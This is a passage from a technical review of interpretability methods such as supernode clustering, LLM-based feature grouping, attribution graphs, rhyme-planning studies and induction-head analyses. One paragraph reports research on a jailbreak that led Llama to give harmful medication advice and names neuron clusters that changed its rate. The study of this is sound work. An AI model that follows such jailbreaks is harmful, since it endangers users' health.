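| Ordinary mean, normalised clustering | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
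| Ordinary mean, unnormalised clustering | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the raw profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

Both versions with an ordinary mean also set negative similarities to zero. The chosen method doesn't have the highest silhouette score, but the higher-scoring alternative produces very uneven clusters and mixes neurons with opposing effects. That would be a serious fault in a supernode, because those effects would partly cancel when someone steered the whole group. Still, a score of 0.19 is low on a scale that goes up to 1. The silhouette score also uses the same profiles as the clustering, so it measures only how coherent the groups are by the method's own standard.

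#### Which clusters change the answer

Arora and colleagues then switched off one cluster at a time. On the Dallas question, Llama originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Their results list 25 clusters for this prompt, and removing any one of 22 of them left the probability between 94.1% and 98.4%. The other three had larger effects:

- Without "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with 93.4% probability.
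- Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.
- Without "capital city initiation", "Austin" fell to 87.9%.

The names of these three clusters fit their effects, which supports the method. But "Dallas Texas" seems to combine the city and the state in one cluster. People usually draw these as separate boxes, since the main claim is that the model goes from the city to the state and then to the capital. A reader of the automatic diagram could see that the cluster matters without seeing that the state is an intermediate step.

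The other 22 clusters include "Hawaii Hilo", "Las Vegas Nevada" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids". Removing "Hawaii Hilo" left the probability of "Austin" at 96.5%. Arora and colleagues form their clusters across all the questions in the set, so these labels probably describe the prompts on which each cluster is strongest. A small effect doesn't prove that a cluster is useless, because other clusters may compensate when only one is removed. But a reader can't tell from the names that "Dallas Texas" matters here and "Hawaii Hilo" hardly does.

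Clusters that apply to many prompts are better for studying how those prompts differ. Arora and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt that sometimes gets a model to ignore its safety training. Theirs led Llama to give harmful advice about medication. They grouped neurons from more than 150 variants of the prompt into 20 clusters. By their test, the unaltered model gave harmful advice in 28% of responses. Switching off a cluster of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, and doubling the cluster's activity lowered it to 20%. Switching the cluster off also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%, so part of the effect may come from general damage to the model.

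Removing another cluster, labelled "urgent medication reminders", stopped the harmful advice completely. The researchers think this cluster handles instruction-following in general, because it acts mainly at the last token before the response. Its name could mislead readers into concluding that the jailbreak depends on the model's representation of urgent medication.

### Grouping by a language model

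Patel and colleagues use the simplest method of the three. They ask OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to sort written descriptions of features into groups. Their graphs come from Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoders. GPT-5 mini first describes every feature from five passages of text that activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The grouping then has three phases:

1. GPT-5 mini reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes groups.
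2. It sorts the remaining features in batches of 50, adding a new group only if none fits.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups that are irrelevant to the prompt.

The instructions contain many of the judgements a human researcher would make. GPT-5 mini must separate features that represent a word from those that promote it, leave purely grammatical features ungrouped, and use the prompt to decide how fine the distinctions between features need to be. On the Dallas question, for instance, it may group the neighbouring states together but should keep Texas separate. A graph with about 80 features costs three to six cents to process, and one with about 585 costs around 60 cents.

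#### Comparison with 15 human-made groupings

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with the human ones using two tests, with a language model as the judge in both. In feature detection, the judge sees a description of the group and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one that belongs to the group. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. In text detection, the judge has to pick the five passages out of ten that activate the group's features, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

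| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |

The automatic groups seem much better than the manual ones on feature detection and about equal on text detection. The text result is probably the fairer comparison, because GPT-5 mini formed its groups by reading feature descriptions, and feature detection measures whether features with similar descriptions are grouped together. People also used other information, such as the graph's edges, which doesn't raise the score on this test. The number of grouped features also matters, because the wrong options come from ungrouped features. A method that groups almost everything relevant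 may leave wrong options that are easy to reject.

The results held up with two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, though Claude gave lower scores overall. A bias in GPT-5 mini towards its own work is therefore unlikely to explain the results. However, grouping by the same descriptions that the test uses still gives an advantage.

#### Capitals, neurons and Wikipedia

The strongest result comes from 100 questions that ask for the capital of the state or country containing a given place, so the model has to work out the state or country first. Patel and colleagues found a group for this intermediate step in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, GPT-5 mini hadn't grouped the relevant features, and in the third those features were missing from the graph. Switching the intermediate group off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activity raised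 it. The direction of these effects supports the grouping without relying on descriptions of the features.

The same procedure worked less well on neurons. Using the tracing software from *ADAG*, Patel and colleagues kept 150 neurons per graph, and GPT-5 mini placed only 21.6% of them in groups, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, it formed a "Vermont" group from the transcoder features but not from the neurons. This may be because many individual neurons have no clear description, or because the traced model spreads "Vermont" across more neurons than the graph contains.

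Grouping features quickly also lets researchers search for prompts worth studying. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were. They reviewed the top ten by hand and considered two interesting. In one, Gemma completes "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contains groups about rivers, although the passage doesn't mention water, and Gemma's further text referred to the Flathead River. The researchers suggest that Gemma was planning ahead. The search yielded only two interesting cases, but checking all 1,000 graphs by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

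### Groups that are easy to describe but explain little

Arithmetic is a good test of grouping because earlier work had already found a structure to look for. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers and had a language model sort the resulting 1,885 group names. Only 12 described a step of the calculation, while about 65% described symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign" or particular digits, and 29% described outputting a number in general.

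These groups still scored well on the description tests, reaching 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection in a sample of 20 arithmetic graphs. A judge can easily recognise features that respond to a plus sign, so a "plus sign" group gets a high score, but the group doesn't help explain how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

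The grouping may not be the only cause of the failure. The clearest evidence for separate pathways comes from Claude, and Gemma may add differently. Gemma's graphs also explain less of the answer. In the two published examples, the next token is only the first digit of the sum, "5" for 114 + 405 and "1" for 60 + 90, so the last-digit pathway may contribute little to that digit. But the first digit depends on the size of the sum, and the groups don't show how the model estimates that either.

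The Claude study also tests more directly whether a group works as a unit. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features in 36 + 59. As the diagram predicted, this disrupted the later last-digit features but left most of the magnitude features intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, though the exact number is weaker evidence. If the model had treated the 6 as another 9, the last digit would be 8, as observed. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, and the model answered 91.

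In this experiment, Ameisen and colleagues usually alter all the features in a box together and report the range of layers with the largest effect, so a feature that does nothing could stay in the box unnoticed. To find such features, an experimenter would have to alter each one separately and check whether it pushes the later boxes in the same direction as the others. Two-digit addition would be a convenient place to start, because researchers can record how every feature responds to all 10,000 possible problems.

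## Labels, prose walkthroughs and intervention figures

A supernode diagram needs labels for its boxes, a prose explanation of what they do together and evidence that the original model works the same way. Lindsey and colleagues provide all three in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with figures of intervention experiments as the evidence.

### The Dallas example, step by step

Their introductory example uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A person would probably answer in two steps, first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. They start by asking whether a language model does the same or takes a shortcut, for example because it memorised a similar sentence during training. Readers then know to look in the diagram for a box for Texas, a word that the prompt doesn't contain.

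The researchers then label the features and group them into boxes. Before the full diagram, they show a fragment with three boxes, in which "capital" promotes "say a capital", which promotes "say Austin". This lets readers practise reading the arrows on a simple case.

The summary diagram adds the other path, which runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" and joins the first on the way to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues describe the paths in prose and conclude that the model reasons in two steps here, but that a shortcut also exists.

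The account so far describes only the replacement model. To test it on Claude itself, the researchers inhibited one box at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activity. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with words that weren't capitals. One path therefore seems to supply the place and the other the kind of answer.

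In the last step, the swap described earlier, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed stronger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features in those cases fit less naturally into the circuit. A very strong injection might also push the model towards an answer by a route it doesn't normally use, so the swap between two states is better evidence than the swaps that needed stronger injections.

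### What the walkthrough adds and leaves out

The diagram shows two parallel paths without indicating which to read first. The walkthrough orders them and explains each box's purpose by relating it to the opening question. It also draws attention to the shortcut, which is a second way the model gets to Austin. A reader who saw only an extra arrow might take it for a minor detail.

However, the walkthrough doesn't show how much of the answer depends on each route. The swap provides a little evidence. The researchers left the "Dallas" features active, so any shortcut from Dallas was presumably still promoting "Austin", but the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step route can therefore outweigh any such shortcut, at least at the intervention strengths they chose.

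A simple diagram can also make a model's processing of several prompts look more alike than it is. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and drew nearly the same diagram for all three. The shared boxes contain 27 features, of which 20 are active on all three prompts. But only 10 of the 27 appear in all three pruned graphs, so the features that matter most differ more between languages than the boxes suggest.

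The more detailed French diagram includes a "predict size" group that the simpler versions omit because its effect is weaker. Even this diagram can't explain one crucial interaction, in which the features for "opposite" seem to change where attention heads attend, because the method takes attention patterns as given. The researchers present this case as a kind of counterexample to their approach.

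Prose can also make a computation sound tidier than it is. In one medical example, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and Claude suggests asking about visual disturbances. The walkthrough is a numbered list in which the symptoms activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder, and these activate features for further symptoms that would confirm it. Lindsey and colleagues write that this mirrors clinical reasoning. They add that pregnancy and then blood pressure contribute by far the most, which a reader might not guess from a list of symptoms.

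In another example, a man has swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and Claude suggests asking about chest pain. That question would help tell two heart conditions apart, but the researchers say they can't see from the graph whether the model is comparing them, and they rightly don't claim that it is.

### A wrong label in 36 + 59

A label is a short interpretation of a feature, based on the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from software-generated labels but generally found human-written ones more reliable. They found it easiest to label features that respond to a particular word or promote a particular next word. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label.

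The researchers could check their labels for addition features by running Claude on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a 100×100 grid. A diagonal line means that the feature responds to a particular sum, and a regular grid of points means that it responds to particular last digits. The plot fully describes when the feature is active within two-digit addition.

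The plots exposed several mistakes. For example, the researchers had concluded from ordinary text that one feature represents a sum ending in 5, because the number that followed it ended in 5. In fact, the feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They call this a lookup table feature, since it works like one entry in a memorised addition table. The two labels make different predictions:

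| Problem | Feature for "6 and 9" | Feature for "sum ends in 5" |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | Active | Active |
| 42 + 73 = 115 | Inactive | Active |
| 36 + 58 = 94 | Inactive | Inactive |

A feature for sums ending in 5 should be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 problems, but a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, in either order, should be active on only 200. In ordinary text, however, a reader sees only examples where the feature is active. The correct next number ends in 5 in all of them, so the reader can't tell from these examples which label is right.

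The wrong label would also have removed a step from the explanation. A feature adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold, so before the threshold its response to two numbers $a$ and $b$ has the form $h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature that adds separate contributions from the two numbers gets the same total input from 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 as from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. No feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers, so the model needs an intermediate step, which the lookup table features provide. With the original label, the diagram would have shown an impossible computation.

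The corrected label also holds outside arithmetic problems. The feature is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the model can find the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

Other errors in the addition study were less clear-cut. The researchers had trouble distinguishing features that estimate a number at different levels of precision, and telling whether a feature responds only to a few inputs or just appears to because those inputs are common in the text sample. They expect labels to be much less reliable for behaviors such as refusals, where dozens of features may differ only slightly and nobody can list all the possible inputs.

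Asking the model how it reached an answer is no substitute for these checks. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it gave a clear and plausible account of the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph shows a different mechanism, with one path for the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum.

### What the intervention figures test

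Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. This makes the figures stronger evidence, because the researchers couldn't rename a box to fit the result. When they inhibited the preeclampsia box, the model's suggested question changed from one about visual disturbances to one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders. The diagram already included those disorders as an alternative diagnosis. An arbitrary intervention could easily have stopped the model from mentioning visual disturbances, but it would be unlikely to produce a symptom of the other diagnosis.

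Three choices make the evidence weaker than the figures may suggest.

First, the experimenters alter whole boxes at once, so the figures test a group and not each of its members.

Second, they use strong interventions. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the output, so they have to set them to negative multiples of their original activity. Suppose that "Austin" leads the next-best answer by 5 logits and the "Texas" features contribute 2 of these. Setting the features to zero would reduce the lead to 3, and the model would still answer "Austin". Setting them to −2 times their original activity would reduce the lead by 6, to −1, and the model would give a different answer. This change would show that the features favour "Austin", but not that they are necessary for that answer. The researchers suspect that they need strong interventions because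 their features capture the mechanism incompletely.

The third choice is the range of layers to intervene on. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so adding its effect at each one while the model runs could count the same effect twice. Constrained patching avoids this by calculating the altered MLP outputs for the chosen range in advance and holding them fixed while the later layers respond.

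Within the chosen range, direct effects are therefore certain to match the graph. If the altered feature is in layer 1 and the range extends to layer 5, a feature in layer 3 receives exactly the change that its edge predicts. That change can't affect the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5, because the experimenters hold them fixed. The model can differ from the graph only after layer 5, either because the graph omits some mechanisms or because a predicted chain of effects doesn't exist in the original model. A figure in which inhibiting "Dallas" weakens "Texas" may thus provide little evidence for the graph, depending on the layers involved. The change in the model's answer is much better evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues also regard it as the most important.

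The researchers typically try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which tends to exaggerate the effect. Publishing the results for every range would be more informative, because a graph also predicts which ranges should work. In the acronym example from the previous section, the "Analytics" features act mainly through boxes in layer 13 and later. Their effect should therefore level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range covers more of those boxes and prevents them from responding. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues plotted the effect of each "Analytics" feature across ranges.

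Lindsey and colleagues also reported interventions that didn't work as expected. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, Claude normally says that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model named a seemingly random sport, as they had predicted from their diagram. But activating the "unknown name" features on the question about Michael Jordan didn't make the model decline to answer. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

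### The cases that get published

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of their prompts, and their published cases come from that quarter. They describe these cases as a biased sample and as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They also call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

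The interventions tested the Dallas prompt directly, so this selection doesn't weaken the evidence that Claude used an intermediate "Texas" step there. But the published successes can't show how common such mechanisms are, or that Claude usually reasons in clear steps. Prompts that the model answers through hundreds of small influences, or by choosing where to attend, are less likely to produce a readable graph, so they are probably underrepresented among the published cases.

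### Rhyme planning and its follow-ups

The best test of a published explanation is to have other researchers examine it. Several groups have done this for the rhyme-planning example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the newline token, before the second line begins. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to write the second line word by word and choose a rhyme at the end. Features for the sound of "grab it" activate the "rabbit" and "habit" features, which later promote the final word. The "rabbit" features also promote features for comparisons, which help produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. The researchers conclude that the model chooses a target word in advance and writes towards it.

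To test this, they suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote a different line that led to "habit". When they suppressed both candidates and activated a "green" feature at each token in turn, it had an effect only at the newline. Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One example they present as a success ends with "hare", so the injected feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

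These experiments are good evidence that a word injected at the newline can shape the whole line. It is less clear how often the model plans like this on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They say the transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

#### The same prompt in a small model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave nearly the same prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it met two criteria:

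- The feature promotes a particular word that appears later in the output.
- Suppressing it early changes the next word and at least one word in between, and removes the later word.

No feature met both criteria at any point in the line. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined with features for the sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues conclude that Gemma probably improvises the rhyme. Their method could miss a plan that the features don't capture, but it did find planning when the same model wrote code. In one task, Gemma had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python counts as item 1. A feature for the "1" was already influencing the model several tokens earlier, when it wrote a comma, and suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead.

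#### Rhymes in 23 open models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) came to almost the opposite conclusion. They object that the original evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't reproduce. Their method doesn't need transcoders, so they could apply it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

They wrote first lines for ten families of rhymes and averaged each model's activity at the end of the lines in each family. They multiplied the difference between two families' averages by 1.5 to get a steering vector, then added it at a single token near the end of a new first line. The steered models rhymed with the new family about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one. For example, Gemma2 9B ended a line with "where true joy will sing" before steering and "bathed in a golden light" after steering towards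 "-ight".

Steering alone doesn't show when a model chooses its rhyme. A vector added to the last word of the first line changes the word the model has to rhyme with, so even a model that looked back at this word only at the end of the second line would switch to the new rhyme.

Maar and colleagues therefore ran another test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word with no cue that it should rhyme. All the models produced a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. This is better evidence that the earlier words lead up to the rhyme, although the model may have started preparing for it only a few words before the end. The researchers call implicit planning a universal mechanism, but their tests don't support a claim that broad if planning means choosing a particular word before the line begins.

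#### Looking ahead and writing towards a goal

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes forward planning from backward planning. Forward planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to produce a certain word or concept later. Backward planning requires the same representation to make the model write a context that suits that word. Ameisen was a core contributor to the original study, so this paper isn't an independent check, but its results limit how far the original claim extends.

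In one study of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the largest model plans ahead on a simple task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it chooses "an" instead of "a" because features for "accountant" are already active. Switching these features off made the model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them helped in cases where it had failed to do so. Strengthening random features didn't help.

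Rhyming couplets produced weaker results. In the larger models, attribution graphs show a circuit that generates most of the second line with little planning. Features that detect when the line is about to end then cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound. Steering on the last word can't rule out this kind of late choice.

The researchers then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The words in between also changed, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers cut off the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about as often after the original words as after the altered ones. By their definition, the models mostly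 plan forward but not backward. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night", and this kind of planning increased with model size.

#### Testing the newline

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for where language models represent a coming rhyme. Using simple classifiers called probes, it finds that the rhyme becomes readable from the newline as models get larger. But a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information passes from the last word before the newline to the newline itself. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering at the last word changed the rhyme, while steering at the newline had no more effect than noise.

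*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeats the original newline experiments on small open models with cross-layer transcoders. In all seven test settings, steering had its effect at a single position, as in the original figure. But that position was the same whichever direction was injected, and only the size of the effect depended on the feature. A sharp peak at one token is therefore weak evidence that a particular feature represents a plan. In 8,640 lines the models composed, steering at the newline never changed the rhyme, but steering with the same directions did change it when applied as the model produced the rhyming word.

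According to the paper, these models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, although Anthropic hasn't published Claude's size. Planning may therefore begin at a size somewhere between the two, as the results on Qwen-3 suggest, or the small models may store plans in a form that their transcoders don't capture. Neither possibility refutes the account of Claude. Its strongest evidence is the experiment in which the wording of the whole line changed to suit the new target, which outsiders can't repeat without access to the model.

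## One mechanism, induction, in three formats

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Researchers call it induction when a model predicts B after the pattern A B … A. They have explained induction with a schematic of two attention heads, an analysis of weights and an attribution graph, so the three formats can be compared on the same mechanism. The schematic and the weight analysis describe small transformers without MLP layers, while the graph describes Claude 3.5 Haiku.

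### Two heads and an arrow

In the simplest version, two heads do the work in turn:

1. At "Sally", a previous-token head attends to the word before and adds "Aunt" to the residual stream there.
2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head produces a query for "Aunt". The key at "Sally" matches it, because the first head has put "Aunt" there.
3. The induction head copies "Sally" to the last position, which raises the logit of "Sally".

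A schematic can show this with just two boxes and an arrow from the previous-token head into the keys of the induction head. Elhage and colleagues call such a connection K-composition. The induction head's attention pattern alone would show that the head attends to "Sally" but not why, and it would leave out the role of the previous-token head.

The drawing doesn't show how closely the two words have to match, so a reader would probably assume they must be identical. It also doesn't show that when there is no match, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does almost nothing.

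### The same mechanism in the weights

Elhage and colleagues looked for the two steps in the weights of a two-layer transformer. If the previous-token head attends only to the word before, the matching step depends on one matrix:

$$M = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ determines what the previous-token head copies, and $W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}$ determines which queries and keys match in the induction head. The product's entry for a pair of tokens is the attention score that the induction head gives a position when one token is the current token and the other came just before that position. A second matrix describes the copying step by mapping the token the head attends to onto the logits. These products resemble the expanded weights in the Distill articles, but computing them doesn't require ignoring any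 ReLUs, because the model has no MLP layers.

In a made-up example, the entry of $M$ for "Aunt" and "Aunt" is 6, the entry for "Aunt" and "Uncle" is 2, and all others are 0. In "Aunt Sally met Uncle Bob. Aunt", the position of "Sally" gets a score of 6, the position of "Bob" gets 2 and the other five get 0. After the softmax, the head gives "Sally" about 97% of its attention and "Bob" about 2%. The schematic would show only that the head attends to "Sally".

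The difficulty is the size of these matrices, each of which has around 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database, where the algorithm isn't mysterious but is too big for anyone to hold in their head.

They therefore summarised each matrix by its eigenvalues. If $Mv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is positive, the group of tokens that $v$ represents promotes itself, as a matching or copying matrix should. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. The researchers had picked these heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head, but this did not guarantee the result, because a strong connection need not be positive.

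The summary can still mislead. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet its top-left entry means that the first token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, not proof.

When tested on random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current one. Random text gives no clue about which words usually go together, so this is good evidence that the mechanism is general.

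A later correction fixed a bug in the diagram of how strongly heads in the two layers connect. The faulty calculation happened to pick up mainly the connection that induction needs. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even in this small model, a schematic with one previous-token head leaves out part of the mechanism.

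Weights can reveal mistakes on inputs nobody has tried. In a one-layer model, a head stores where it attends separately from which next words it promotes. A head that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Researchers found many errors of this kind by reading the weight matrices.

The method has so far worked best on very small models. Elhage and colleagues made little progress on MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

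### The attribution graph finds "Sally" but not the reason

For the same prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the word "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. Ameisen and colleagues admit that the graph misses the interesting part, which is that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The graph can't show this because the method freezes attention patterns. They concede that earlier methods explained this case and that theirs might count as a regression. They call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts because of this omission.

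The two-head schematic predicts that the match would disappear if the first "Aunt" were "Uncle", and the toy matrix above predicts a much weaker match. The graph gives no prediction for this change, because it treats the attention to "Sally" as fixed.

Extending the calculation through the attention pattern might not help. Elhage and colleagues point out that when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change to its keys hardly alters the pattern. A method that measures small changes would then assign little attribution to the first "Aunt", although the head depends on it.

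The graph for the multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended (answer "B", 1945) has the same gap. Investigating by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They guessed that information about the letter moves to "1945", and that the last position attends there because of the "correct answer" features, but they could not test this with the graph.

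### Attributing attention to features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap four months later. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \left(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

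Here $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ at the attending position, $b_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ at the position it could attend to, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions. The researchers call these terms QK attributions. They also calculate head loadings, which measure how much each head contributes to an edge in the graph.

Head loadings required a change to the graph, because information can travel between two transcoder features several layers apart through a huge number of chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore put features on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer of heads. However, this makes the effects that pass through MLP layers nonlinear, and these effects may be harder to interpret or hold only for one prompt.

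#### What the heads match on

On the "Sally" prompt, the important heads seem to combine two rules: attend to names, and attend to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of where these heads attend, which left what the heads copy unchanged. Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names instead. This is strong evidence that the heads use these features to determine where to attend.

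In the two-box schematic, the first head copies whatever token came before, but the heads in Claude that carry "Aunt" to "Sally" mainly match features for first names with features for titles that precede names, such as "Mr.". The schematic also suggests a single induction head, whereas the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, because they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads after freezing the attention patterns of the other heads.

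Claude uses more rules to complete longer names. When a prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with a second "Aunt Mary", Claude predicts "Sue". One pair of features matches "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and another independently matches the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues call even this account "a dramatic oversimplification", and they did not study how word order matters.

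QK attributions also explain an attention score, not the resulting attention pattern. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 3 and there is one other position. "Sally" gets about 88% of the attention if the other position's score is 1, but only about 12% if it is 5. A reader therefore has to inspect the other positions too, and the method doesn't yet identify the important ones automatically.

#### Multiple choice and bananas

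For the multiple-choice question, the new method supports much of the earlier guess. The heads that retrieve the answer attend more to positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C. They still could not explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from the question.

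Another example shows that which heads carry information can matter as much as the features. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed the step that judges the statement, but these features don't make clear why the answers differ. They differ because one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set does when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

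Kamath and colleagues also partly explained the attention in the French prompt for the opposite of "small", which Lindsey and colleagues could not explain. Features for "opposite" help to determine when certain heads attend to the adjective. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited these features, Claude began to suggest synonyms of "small".

#### What the same heads do elsewhere

A head's role on one prompt may be a small part of what it does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku across a broad sample of text. None of the strongest examples for the head that selects multiple-choice answers came from a multiple-choice question. This head seems to find whatever the model has marked as relevant and help repeat it, for instance in a dialogue between two speakers. The researchers think this is one general behaviour but aren't sure.

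Their results on induction extend the schematic without replacing it. Some heads match related words, such as "aunt" with "uncle", instead of identical ones. So changing the first "Aunt" to "Uncle" might not stop Claude from saying "Sally", contrary to what one would expect from the schematic. In a rhyming poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matches the vowel sound, then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would copy a word.

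A single head may also be the wrong unit to draw. *Progress on Attention*, a set of informal notes by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, compares learned attention features that can combine several heads with features restricted to one head. At the same accuracy, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. The team takes this as evidence that models spread one attention behaviour over several heads. They see explaining why models attend where they do as the main remaining problem. According to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, researchers still lack the tools to do this.

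### Comparing the formats and their scores

The supernode diagram has its own row in the table because authors simplify a pruned graph a second time to draw it.

| Format | Unit drawn | Scope | What it drops | How researchers measured faithfulness | Who chose the simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight diagram or matrix | Neurons, or pairs of tokens | All inputs | Small weights and some nonlinear steps | A hand-built copy (curves); eigenvalues and random tokens (induction) | Researchers, usually by the size of weights |
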